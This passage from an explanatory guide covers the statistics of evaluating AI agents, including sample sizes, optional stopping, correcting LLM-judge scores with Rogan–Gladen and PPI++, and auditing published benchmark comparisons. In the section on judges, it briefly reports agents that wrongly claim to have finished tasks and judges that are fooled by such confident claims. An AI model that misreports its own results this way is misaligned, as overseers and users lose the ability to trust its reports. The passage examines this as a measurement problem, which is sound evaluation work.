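One run per task is enough if the difference that matters is larger than the minimum detectable effect, which is about 10 points with 200 tasks like those in the example. It is also enough if new tasks are plentiful and cost little more than runs, because the money is then better spent on tasks. Zhou and colleagues note that resampling the tasks gives a correct interval for performance on new tasks even with one run each, because the variation between task scores already includes the random variation in the runs.

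Running each task once doesn't let you estimate how consistent the agent is or compute an interval for its performance on these particular tasks. Repeating a random subset of tasks is a compromise that takes few extra runs. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) considered 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a limit of 1,100 runs in total. Their design runs every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If the two runs of a task rarely disagree, the remaining planned runs probably would not have changed the score much.

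In 15 of 16 model configurations, their intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 randomly chosen runs, typically by about 31%. These intervals are for the average over the 4,400 planned runs, so they don't cover new tasks. For agents A and B, a similar plan would run all 200 tasks once and 50 of them twice, which would be enough to tell whether more repeats are worthwhile.

### Changing the plan after seeing results

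Cheng and colleagues choose all the runs before they see any outcomes, and their guarantee depends on this. If a team compares two equally good agents after every 200 tasks, up to 1,000, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, it will find a "significant" difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Even testing only twice, by doubling the number of tasks when the first result isn't significant, raises the rate to about 8%.

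Adding runs only where an agent did badly inflates its score. Suppose agent B passes a task half the time. If the team reruns the task whenever B fails and counts a pass on either attempt, B's expected score is 75%. Averaging the two attempts reduces the bias, but the expected score is still 62.5%, because B gets a second attempt only after a failure. Repeating randomly chosen tasks, or all tasks for both agents, avoids this bias.

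Picking the best of several versions also exaggerates the score. Messing gives the expected exaggeration as the standard deviation of the noise multiplied by the expected maximum of that many random draws. Suppose a team tries six equally good prompts for agent A, running each once on the same 200 tasks. The noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and the expected maximum of six draws is 1.27 standard deviations, so the best score will be about 2.8 points too high on average. A fresh run of the winning prompt removes this exaggeration.

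However, fresh runs on the same tasks do not remove all the luck from a comparison. If A and B were equally good over all tasks of this kind, a 5-point lead for B on 200 of them would be partly due to tasks that happened to suit B. If both agents ran again on those tasks, B's expected lead would be 1.2 points, because about a quarter of the variance in the lead came from the choice of tasks. New tasks are therefore a better test of the lead.

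Teams that want the option of stopping early can plan two equally spaced looks at the results and test at the 2.9% level each time, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Teams that want to look more often can use the stricter kind of test that Kotawala applied. An evaluator who has already looked and then adds runs can still publish the new result, but should report the original one beside it and say why the plan changed.

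## Correcting a score for the judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge passes failed runs and rejects successful ones can use those error rates to estimate how often the agent really succeeds.

### From the judged rate back to the true rate

Let θ be the agent's true success rate, s₁ the judge's sensitivity and s₀ its specificity. The judge passes a share s₁ of the successes and a share 1 − s₀ of the failures, so its expected pass rate is

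p = θ × s₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − s₀)

For this section, suppose that the judge's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 80%, instead of the values in the original example. The judged rates are then:

| True success rate | Judged pass rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 34% |
| 40% | 48% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 100% | 90% |

The judge overrates weak agents, because they produce many failures that it can pass by mistake, and underrates strong agents, because they produce many successes that it can wrongly reject. The two errors cancel at a true success rate of (1 − s₀)/((1 − s₀) + (1 − s₁)), which is 67% here. This rate is much higher for a lenient judge. The GPT-4.1-mini judge in Im's study, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 8%, would overrate any agent whose true success rate was below about 97%.

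Each 20-point difference in true success shrinks to 14 points in the judged rate. The ratio, 0.7, is Youden's J, or s₁ + s₀ − 1. (In this section J always means Youden's J, not the variance between judges.) Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (p + s₀ − 1)/J

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For agent A, it gives (0.62 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70, or 60%.

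The formula can produce impossible values. If the judge passed 15% of an agent's runs, the estimate would be −7%, because a judge with these error rates should pass at least 20% of any agent's runs. Evaluators usually report such a result as zero, but it can mean that the error rates are wrong for that agent.

### An interval that includes the labelled sample

The 60% is uncertain because A attempted only 200 tasks, and also because the error rates come from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine both kinds of uncertainty in one standard error:

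SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁ ) / J

Here m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled successes and failures. With 100 of each, A's standard error is 6.0 points, compared with 3.4 for the raw score. Dividing by J accounts for more than half of the increase, since it alone would raise the standard error to 4.9.

Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary wrong one to each labelled group, and adjust the judged rate similarly. Without these imaginary verdicts, a judge that made no mistakes on a small sample would appear perfect. The resulting 95% interval for A is 48% to 72%, compared with 55% to 69% for the raw score. If the score comes from several runs per task or from related tasks, the appropriate squared standard error from the earlier section replaces p(1 − p)/n.

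In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labels, confidence intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The number of labels needed depends on how many tasks there are. For agent A, the interval would extend this far on either side of the estimate:

| Labels of each kind | 200 tasks | Unlimited tasks |
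|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16.6 points | 13.5 points |
| 100 | 11.7 points | 6.7 points |
| 400 | 10.2 points | 3.4 points |
| Unlimited | 9.6 points | 0 |

With 200 tasks, going from 100 to 400 labels of each kind barely narrows the interval, but when there are thousands of tasks, the number of labels becomes the main limit on how narrow the interval can be.

Lee and colleagues also derive how to divide a fixed number of labels between failures and successes:

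m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √( (1 − s₀)/(1 − s₁) )

For A, this gives 93 failures and 107 successes out of 200, which is close to an equal split. If the judge had passed only 30% of the runs, the best split would be about 153 failures and 47 successes. The evaluator can start with ten labels of each kind, use them to estimate the error rates, and then choose how to split the rest.

Correcting a score removes bias but adds noise, and the noise can outweigh the benefit. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by win rate, using 10% of the human-labelled comparisons to estimate the judge's errors. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the corrected scores reproduced the human ranking in 37 of 100 random splits of the data, while the raw scores never did. But with GPT-4.1 as the judge, correction lowered the number of splits from 86 to 46. When 40% of the comparisons were used to estimate the errors, correction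 raised GPT-4.1's number from 61 to 75.

### When the judge is easier on one agent

If the same error rates apply to agent B, its score changes from 67% to 67.1%, and its lead over A grows from 5.0 to 7.1 points. The standard error of the lead also grows, from 3.5 to 5.1 points, so the lead is no more convincing than before. Shared error rates cannot reverse the order of two agents, because the correction only divides the gap by J.

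If the judge fails only 65% of B's failures while its sensitivity stays at 90%, B's corrected score is (0.67 + 0.65 − 1)/0.55, or 58.2%, which puts A ahead. The order reverses when the specificity on B's runs is below 67.5%. With 100 labels of each kind for each agent, A's lead of 1.8 points has a standard error of about 8 points, so the evaluation no longer shows which agent is better.

A difference like this can arise even if the judge has no bias towards B itself. Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures in which the agent admits it could not finish, but only 50% of those in which the agent claims success. If A admits 75% of its failures and B admits 37.5% of its failures, the judge's specificity is 80% on A and 65% on B.

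Judges appear to rely on such claims. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested on tau2-bench whether judges could distinguish real successes from false ones, in which the agent wrongly claims to have finished. It measured AUROC, here the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification. The judges also rated trajectories with the vocabulary of agents admitting failure as more likely to have failed than those with confident claims, whatever the actual outcome.

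Specificity also varied between agents on phone tasks. In Wang and colleagues' data, judges built on Qwen2.5-VL correctly marked as failures 87% of the failed runs by agents from their own model family, but only 68% of those by other agents. Some of the false passes came from runs that completed only part of the task or ignored a condition such as "cheapest". An agent that often fails in these ways will therefore get more false passes than one that stops with an error message.

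Some failures don't show up in the judge's input. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults in four categories that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the original, correct runs just as often because its input was identical. Its J for these faults was therefore zero, and no statistical correction can supply the missing information. With instructions to check each step, the same model caught every fault in these categories and flagged none of 100 correct runs. Real trajectories are messier than this scripted test, but improving the judge's input is worth trying before any statistical correction.

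### Borrowed error rates and a result with the wrong sign

Reusing one agent's error rates for another saves labels, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong. If an evaluator corrects B's score with error rates measured on A, the resulting bias is

(θ_B × Δs₁ − (1 − θ_B) × Δs₀) / J_A

where Δs₁ and Δs₀ are B's sensitivity and specificity minus A's. In the example, Δs₁ is zero and Δs₀ is −0.15, so the bias is 0.418 × 0.15/0.70, or 9 points. This is the difference between B's 58.2% and 67.1%. The division by J means that a weak judge turns even a small mismatch into a large error.

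Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each system, the difference between the two values (ΔJ), and an interval for each. In simulations with a true gap of 5 points, correction with shared error rates became steadily more biased as ΔJ grew. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, this correction gave an estimate further from the truth than the raw verdicts did.

Fiedler also tested the methods on two models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions. The judges read a model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The shared correction used error rates measured on Qwen 2.5 7B to correct the scores of both Qwen and Gemma 3 12B. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen, in percentage points, was:

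| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |

In biology, Gemma was slightly better than Qwen, but correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the corrected gap was 21.8 points in the same direction. The main cause was a difference in sensitivity, as Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but it made the interval too wide to be useful because J for Gemma was only 0.09.

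The diagnostics gave a clear warning in biology, where ΔJ was −0.29 with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13. They gave no clear warning in mathematics, where both values of J were moderate and the interval for ΔJ included zero, but the shared correction wrongly put Qwen ahead. A ΔJ close to zero is therefore not enough to justify using a shared correction, especially when two systems are nearly tied.

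Detecting a mismatch also takes many labels. With 100 labels of each kind for each agent, the ΔJ of 0.15 between A and B would have an interval from about 0.00 to 0.30, so an evaluator would miss a difference of that size about half the time. By then the evaluator also has separate labels for each agent, and so has little reason to use shared error rates.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen method uses human labels only to learn the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) instead uses them to measure the judge's average error on the runs being scored. It works as follows:

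1. People label a random sample of the agent's runs.
2. The evaluator calculates the judge's pass rate on the remaining runs.
3. On the labelled runs, the evaluator subtracts the judge's pass rate from the human one.
4. Adding this difference to the rate from step 2 gives the estimate.

Suppose people label 50 of agent A's 200 runs. The people and the judge both pass 28 of these runs and both fail 14. Only the judge passes another 5, and only the people pass the other 3. The human pass rate is 62% and the judge's is 66%, so the judge is 4 points too lenient on this sample. The judge passes 91 of the remaining 150 runs, or 60.7%. Subtracting the 4 points gives a PPI estimate of 56.7%.

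An improved version, PPI++, starts from the human pass rate and adjusts it for the possibility that the labelled sample is unusually easy or hard:

θ = human rate on labelled runs + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled runs − judge's rate on labelled runs)

The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the best weight is the unlabelled share of the runs multiplied by how much more often people pass a run when the judge passes it than when the judge fails it. Here it is 0.75 × (28/33 − 3/17), or 0.50. The judge's pass rate was 5.3 points lower on the unlabelled runs than on the labelled ones, which suggests that the labelled runs were slightly easier, so PPI++ lowers the estimated pass rate from the human figure of 62% to 59.3%.

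These are the results of four methods on the same data:

| Method | Estimate for A | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 62.0% | 6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 53.7% | 10.6 points |
| PPI | 56.7% | 6.9 points |
| PPI++ | 59.3% | 5.6 points |

Rogan–Gladen does worst because it does not directly use the human pass rate and divides all its noise by J. If J is near zero, its standard error becomes very large, whereas the weight in PPI++ falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the human pass rate.

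Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this ordering holds generally for large random samples. PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and for pass-or-fail verdicts no standard method has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight. They also tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals from PPI++ averaged 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. However, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges' verdicts did not reduce the number of labels needed there.

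A judge's value for PPI++ depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally precise without the judge:

effective labels = m/(1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

where m is the number of labelled runs and N the total. In the example, ρ² is 0.43, so 50 labels are worth about 74. In Arawjo's simulations with 1,000 judged items, a ρ² of 0.4 increased the effective number of labels by about half, and below 0.2 the gain was too small to justify using the judge. Arawjo recommends at least 30 random labels for each system, because the correction can perform poorly with very few.

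Scores from a judge that agrees closely with people still need correcting. Arawjo simulated judges that favoured one of two equally good systems. For scores on a rating scale, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard measures, a level that researchers often call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that such a judge has little random error to mask its bias, so the bias is more likely to produce a statistically significant difference. For pass-or-fail verdicts, false positives became less common as kappa rose, but in one simulation a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced them 37% of the time.

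To compare two agents with PPI++, people label both agents' runs on the same random tasks, and the evaluator applies the method to the difference on each task. Each agent has its own labels, so the result is not biased when the judge's error rates differ between agents. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction and put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. Gemma was in fact ahead, but its true lead of 4.8 points still falls outside the interval.

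### Labels from a different set of runs

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen because calibration labels often come from an older or differently chosen set of runs. They argue that the true success rate can differ between those runs and the runs being scored while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In that case Rogan–Gladen remains valid but PPI does not, because the judge's average error depends on the mix of successes and failures.

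In their example, the judge's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 70%. If 75% of the labelled runs are successes, the judge's false passes and false fails cancel, so PPI makes no correction. If only 50% of the new runs are successes, the judge passes 60% of them. The PPI estimate of the success rate is then also 60%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 50%.

This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' proofs, which assume that the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs being scored. Chen and colleagues leave differences between the two sets to future work. Fiedler connects the two positions by showing that, if the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, PPI++ can use another system's labels without bias only if λ equals 1/J. With that weight, PPI++ is identical to the Rogan–Gladen estimator. PPI++ is more precise only because it uses labels from the system being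 evaluated.

The better method therefore depends on where the labels come from:

| Labelled runs | Method |
|---|---|
| Random sample of the runs being scored | PPI++ |
| Sample of those runs with extra likely failures | PPI++ with weights for the unequal sampling |
| Older runs by the same agent | Rogan–Gladen, if the agent still fails in the same ways |
| Another agent's runs | Neither, without labels to check the error rates |

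Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's error rates may change with the length or style of the outputs. This is a serious limitation for agents, because a new version of an agent usually differs in how it fails as well as how often. If the new version ends its failed runs more confidently, the judge's specificity measured on the old version no longer applies. PPI++ does not assume that the error rates stay the same, but it requires people to label a random sample of the new runs, which can be small.

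### 568 agent trajectories

GLIDE's *Case Study*, from the documentation of a software library for such corrections, applies PPI++ to R-Judge, a set of 568 agent trajectories that experts labelled as safe or unsafe. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled 65.5% of them unsafe, while the experts labelled 52.5% unsafe. The correlation between the judge's labels and the experts' was 0.59. These figures imply that the judge flagged about 92% of the unsafe trajectories but also about 36% of the safe ones.

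A 90% interval based on the judge's verdicts alone would run from about 62% to 69%, far above the experts' figure. To test the corrections, the study hid all but 100 expert labels and repeated this 1,000 times with different selections. The corrected intervals contained the experts' figure about as often as they should and were narrower than those from the 100 labels alone.

The most precise method divided the trajectories by application, such as finance or programming, and took more labels from the groups in which the judge's verdicts varied more. On average, its 100 labels were worth 157. Arawjo's formula gives about 140 for ordinary PPI++. GLIDE also tried labelling trajectories more often when the judge reported low confidence, using weights to correct for the uneven selection, but this was only slightly better than random selection.

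These savings are useful, but they concern one overall rate. The study doesn't compare agents, so it provides no evidence about whether the judge's error rates differ between them.

### When to use human labels alone

For agent A, the Rogan–Gladen correction is a poor use of 200 labels. If people instead labelled all 200 of A's runs, the confidence interval would be ±6.8 points, compared with ±11.7 for the corrected judge score. The correction also needs more than 200 labels, because finding 100 failures by an agent that fails 40% of the time takes about 250 labelled random runs.

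*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge saves labels with this method. Eight models answered MMLU-Pro questions and checked one another's answers. Even with free judge calls and the best division of labels, the correction needed fewer labels than direct checking in only 6 of 56 pairs. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, it never needed fewer. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as checking those answers directly.

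The cost of judge calls makes the comparison even less favourable to the correction. For agent A, an unlimited number of judged runs would reduce the number of labels needed by only 2%. If a judge call costs $0.05, Choi and colleagues' formula implies that the correction saves money only when a human label costs more than about $1,400, even if the agent's runs are free. In their six favourable pairs, this threshold ranged from $0.09 to $21.55.

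With enough labels, PPI++ should do no worse than human labels alone, so the choice depends on whether the gain is worth the extra work. It usually isn't when ρ² is below 0.2, when J is close to zero for either agent, or when people can label every run. With any method, a small labelled sample won't be enough to confirm a five-point difference like the one between A and B. With 50 labelled tasks, human verdicts alone would give the difference a standard error of about 7 points if they varied as much as the judge's. If people can't label more runs, the evaluator should report the raw scores as this judge's verdicts and make no claim about which agent succeeds more often.

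### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human label as the truth, so the correction moves the score towards what the labellers would say, including their mistakes. Suppose that people recognise 90% of successes and 90% of failures, and that an agent's true success rate is 60%. They will pass 58% of its runs. If the judge is perfect, its sensitivity measured against these labels will be 93% and its specificity 86%, and the correction will change the judge's accurate 60% to 58%.

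If experts have carefully reviewed some of the labels, the evaluator can estimate the labellers' own sensitivity and specificity and use the same formula to correct for their errors. Choi and colleagues show how to carry the added uncertainty through to the final score. This added uncertainty depends on how many runs the experts reviewed, so collecting more labels without expert review does not reduce it.

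This correction to the judge's measured error rates also requires that human labellers and the judge make mistakes independently. But an agent's confident final message can mislead both. Labellers would then pass some of the same failed runs as the judge, making the judge look more accurate than it is. Labellers who check the database instead of reading only the conversation are less likely to share the judge's mistakes.

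When nobody knows how reliable the labellers are, one label per run is not enough to determine the true success rate. Evaluators then need several labels per run, a procedure for resolving disagreements, or a program that checks the outcome. If people disagree because the definition of success is vague, as with policy compliance in Im's study, there may be no single true rate. Lee and colleagues suggest that evaluators could then estimate a distribution of human judgments, such as the share of people who would accept each run.

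## Checking a published comparison and reporting your own

A published comparison usually includes a table of scores and a description of the method, but not the individual verdicts or human labels needed to correct the scores. Readers can still estimate how uncertain the scores are and identify which sources of error the evaluators left out.

### How often uncertainty is missing

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 16.0% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and about 17% used a language-model judge for at least part of the scoring.

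A more recent count covers fewer papers, all about agents. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine papers on "agent evolution", in which software rewrites an agent's prompts, notes or tools and keeps the versions that score higher. The papers' main tables had 178 columns of results, each for one model on one benchmark, and none had an error bar. Six columns averaged three runs, 20 came from a single run, and the papers didn't give the number of runs for the other 152. The new method typically beat its strongest competitor by 3.4 points.

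Zeng and colleagues then ran seven such methods themselves, at least eight times each. The standard deviation of a single result was typically between 1.7 and 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, comparing four methods using one run of each would identify the best one only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. Detecting a true lead of 3.4 points there would take about 23 runs of each method. The results vary more, and so require more runs, than they would for a fixed agent, because every run of a method also produces a new version of the agent.

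Leaderboards have an additional problem, because the highest of many scores is usually partly due to luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on SWE-bench Verified, whose leaderboard had 173 entries. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks, noted which entry came first on it, and measured how far that entry's score exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. After scaling this excess to the full benchmark, they estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The record had risen 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, so the typical gain was smaller than the estimated excess in the top score. Thirteen entries had scores too close to the leaders' to tell them apart.

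Xu and colleagues tested the adjustment on 14 benchmarks by ranking the entries on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The adjustment reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

None of these counts covers the reports that AI companies publish with new models, and no such count seems to exist for 2026. Individual benchmark papers give different reasons for leaving out intervals. *ClawForge* (2026), which tests agents on the command line, omits them because its argument depends on large gaps between types of task. That is reasonable, since one run is enough to detect a large gap, but readers should then ignore small differences between models. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) cites the cost of more runs. However, an interval for how an agent would score on new tasks of the same kind needs only one run of each task. *K-Bench* publishes such intervals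 and warns that its design cannot separate a model's ability from variation between runs.

### What to check, in order

An audit starts by checking what the evaluators scored: which tasks, which version of the agent and its software, and whether the grader received an answer, a trajectory or the end state. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found two scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified that were about ten points apart, from evaluations that had put different software around the model. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, they then rated how fully well-known benchmark papers describe their setup, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 and four older benchmarks without agents averaged 0.66, though these averages are rough because one person did all the rating. The papers often described the grader without giving its version.

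A reader should also ask whether the grader rewards something other than the intended skill. Zeng and colleagues found that one released grader for SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, read every cell with a formula as empty. With this grader, GPT-5.4 nano scored 33.5% with its original instructions and 64.6% with instructions that software had improved. Adding one sentence to the original instructions, telling the model to write values instead of formulas, raised its score to 62.5%. After they repaired the grader, the original instructions scored 58.0% and the improved ones 64.7%, so the gain was about 7 points instead of 31. Repeated runs with the faulty grader would still have shown a gain of about 31 points, because it made the same mistake every time.

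The next things to check are the number of tasks and runs, and whether each score is an average, a majority vote or the best of several attempts. If a paper draws conclusions about categories, the relevant count is the number of tasks in each category.

A reader needs to know the judge's model version, prompt, input and number of calls, and how well its scores matched people's on runs by the same agents. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, reports most of this. Claude Sonnet 5 graded every run. Its rubric stayed fixed once grading began, and its instructions were to treat the agent's final report as unverified claims. Three people divided all 396 runs between them and scored them without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's verdicts on which runs had succeeded matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82. Only one person scored each run,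 so the study doesn't show how often people would disagree with each other.

Error bars need particular care because "±" can mean a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% interval. If a paper gives the standard deviation s of an agent's score over k complete runs, the 95% interval for the average score on those tasks is

average ± t × s/√k

The factor t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the fact that a few runs give only a rough estimate of s:

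| Complete runs | t | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.58 × s | ± 2.48 × s |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.45 × s | ± 1.24 × s |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.32 × s | ± 0.72 × s |

With three runs, a correct 95% interval therefore extends about two and a half standard deviations either side of the average.

The reader also needs to know whether an error bar covers the choice of tasks or only repeated runs on the same tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues use the spread between tasks for their main results, but also publish run-to-run intervals so that readers can compare them with Terminal-Bench's. They calculate the run-to-run intervals by multiplying the standard error of five run scores by 1.96. With only five runs, the factor should be 2.78, which would make the intervals about 40% wider.

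A report that claims one agent beats another should give a confidence interval for the difference, preferably from a paired comparison, and state how many agents or versions the evaluators tried.

### An interval that is too narrow

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, tested agents on 94 tasks from seven companies, such as screening job applicants and writing investment reports. They compared 14 combinations of a model and an agent product. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. They ran this combination three times and published a "95% CI" for each type of work. The last column here shows what the interval should be with three runs:

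| Type of work | Tasks | Mean | Standard deviation | Published "95% CI" | 95% t interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 11 | 35.91 | 2.14 | 33.77 to 38.05 | 30.6 to 41.2 |
| Finance and investment | 22 | 70.35 | 1.87 | 68.48 to 72.22 | 65.7 to 75.0 |
| Technology research | 11 | 75.82 | 3.56 | 72.26 to 79.38 | 67.0 to 84.7 |
| Overall | 94 | 64.41 | 1.83 | 62.58 to 66.24 | 59.9 to 69.0 |

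Every published interval is the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. For human resources, that is 35.91 ± 2.14, or 33.77 to 38.05. With three runs, this gives a 77% interval if the run scores follow a normal distribution. The correct margin for a 95% interval is 4.30 × 2.14/√3, or about 5.3 points.

This mistake doesn't affect the scores or the standard deviations, but it weakens the paper's claim that its rankings are reproducible. The next two combinations use the same model in Cursor (61.85) and GitHub Copilot (61.31). Both scores lie outside the published overall interval but inside the corrected one. Lu and colleagues also didn't repeat any of the other 13 combinations, so the three runs provide no direct evidence about how much those scores vary.

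The larger differences are less likely to come from variation between runs. The same model scored 53.45 in Codex, 11 points below its score in Claude Code. If the Codex score varies as much between runs as the Claude Code score, that gap is about five standard errors. The conclusion that the software around a model can greatly affect its score therefore still holds on these tasks.

Human resources is also a poor example of a judge's uncertainty, because a program rather than a judge scored it, by comparing the applicants the agent selected with the companies' real interview decisions. The standard deviation of 2.14 therefore comes from the agent.

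### Estimating the missing error

Even the corrected intervals apply only to the same tasks. A reader can still put an upper limit on the uncertainty for new tasks of the same kind using just the average score and the number of tasks. If task scores lie between 0 and 1 and average p, their variance is at most about p(1 − p), which is the variance of pass-or-fail results with the same average.

The finance tasks are a suitable case because a judge did most of the grading. For an average of 70.35% on 22 tasks, the standard error is at most

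√(0.7035 × 0.2965/22) = 9.7 points

The true standard error is probably lower, because the tasks give partial credit. If the task scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error would be 5.3 points, still about five times the 1.1 points calculated from the three runs (1.87/√3).

A reader can use the same numbers to check a comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code led GPT-5.2 in GitHub Copilot by 7.0 points on the finance tasks. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of a difference is about equal to that of a single score. Even with the lower standard error estimate of 5.3, a lead would need to exceed 10 points to be significant. The tasks may also be less varied than one would expect from a set of 22, since 14 of them require the same kind of research report.

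The overall score gives the six types of work equal weight, so the evaluator combines their standard errors by adding the six squares, taking the square root and dividing by six. The result is at most 4.9 points. The 11-point gap between Claude Code and Codex is more than twice that, but the order of the top three remains uncertain.

Neither calculation includes the judge's systematic errors, and here the judge was Claude Opus 4.6, the same model as in the leading combination. Lu and colleagues had two experts review 1,000 of its verdicts on individual rubric items, from 20 tasks and five combinations. The judge agreed with the stricter expert on 85.0% of items and with the more lenient one on 89.7%, about as often as the experts agreed with each other (84.7%). But the published figures pool all five combinations, so readers can't tell whether the judge was more lenient with its own model.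 Lu and colleagues already have the labels to make a table of false passes and false fails for each combination, which would help show whether it was.

### What official guidance recommends

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, for comment until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is voluntary and covers both language models and agents. Its three parts deal with choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results.

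A second publication, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics and recommends considering generalized linear mixed models. These regressions treat the difficulty of each question as a random quantity, estimate how much it varies, and show which questions are hard. NIST tested them on results from 22 AI models and three benchmarks and found that they can measure uncertainty more efficiently than simpler formulas. This advantage depends on specifying the regression correctly, as the trade publication Executive Gov notes. For a single comparison on 200 tasks, a paired interval is easier for readers to check.

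NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network that includes the UK and the US, gives more direct advice about judges. Evaluators should compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample, check the grader's bias and calibration, and use the same rubric and grader for every system. If they refine a prompt or rubric after seeing early outputs, they should record each change and its effect on the results. The guide also mentions power analysis as a way to check whether a benchmark has enough questions. It doesn't cover agent evaluations or the interpretation of results, and for agents it refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft.

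The same guide lists Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, as a source of ready-made public benchmarks. Evaluators who use one still need to check which judge it calls, how many times it runs each task and what its error bars cover.

Google's advice from October 2026 deals only with the judge, so a team could follow all of it and still run each agent once on too few tasks. In addition to the chance-corrected comparison with people and the use of several judges mentioned earlier, Google recommends scoring the same output repeatedly. Lagonsin reports that Google treats large swings between these scores as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous. Google also suggests using a separate judge for each criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy.

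The two guides also differ on how much human review is needed. Google suggests that comparing several judges can reveal a decline in evaluation quality without immediate human review. NAAIMES recommends periodic human review alongside automatic scoring. Kohli's finding that judges from different companies often make the same mistakes supports NAAIMES's more cautious advice, because judges can keep agreeing while all of them get worse.

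### A report on agents A and B

Researchers have proposed several standard formats for reporting an evaluation. Mustahsan and colleagues suggest a card that lists an agent's accuracy, its intraclass correlation and the variance between runs of the same task. *MERCI Cards* (2026) adds information about the judge. In its example, a judge scored 30 written reports 15 times each, and the card shows both how much the judge's scores varied and how much human reviewers differed from one another. Evaluators using the framework are also supposed to set passing scores in advance, so that they can't choose a threshold to fit the result. The example card records that its evaluators had not done this.

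The template below uses the original evaluation of agents A and B, with one run per task. The details of the judge, the dates and the labelled sample are invented to complete the example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | This judge passed B on more tasks than A, but the difference could be due to chance. |
| Tasks | 200 flight-booking tasks, with no shared templates, fixed before the first run |
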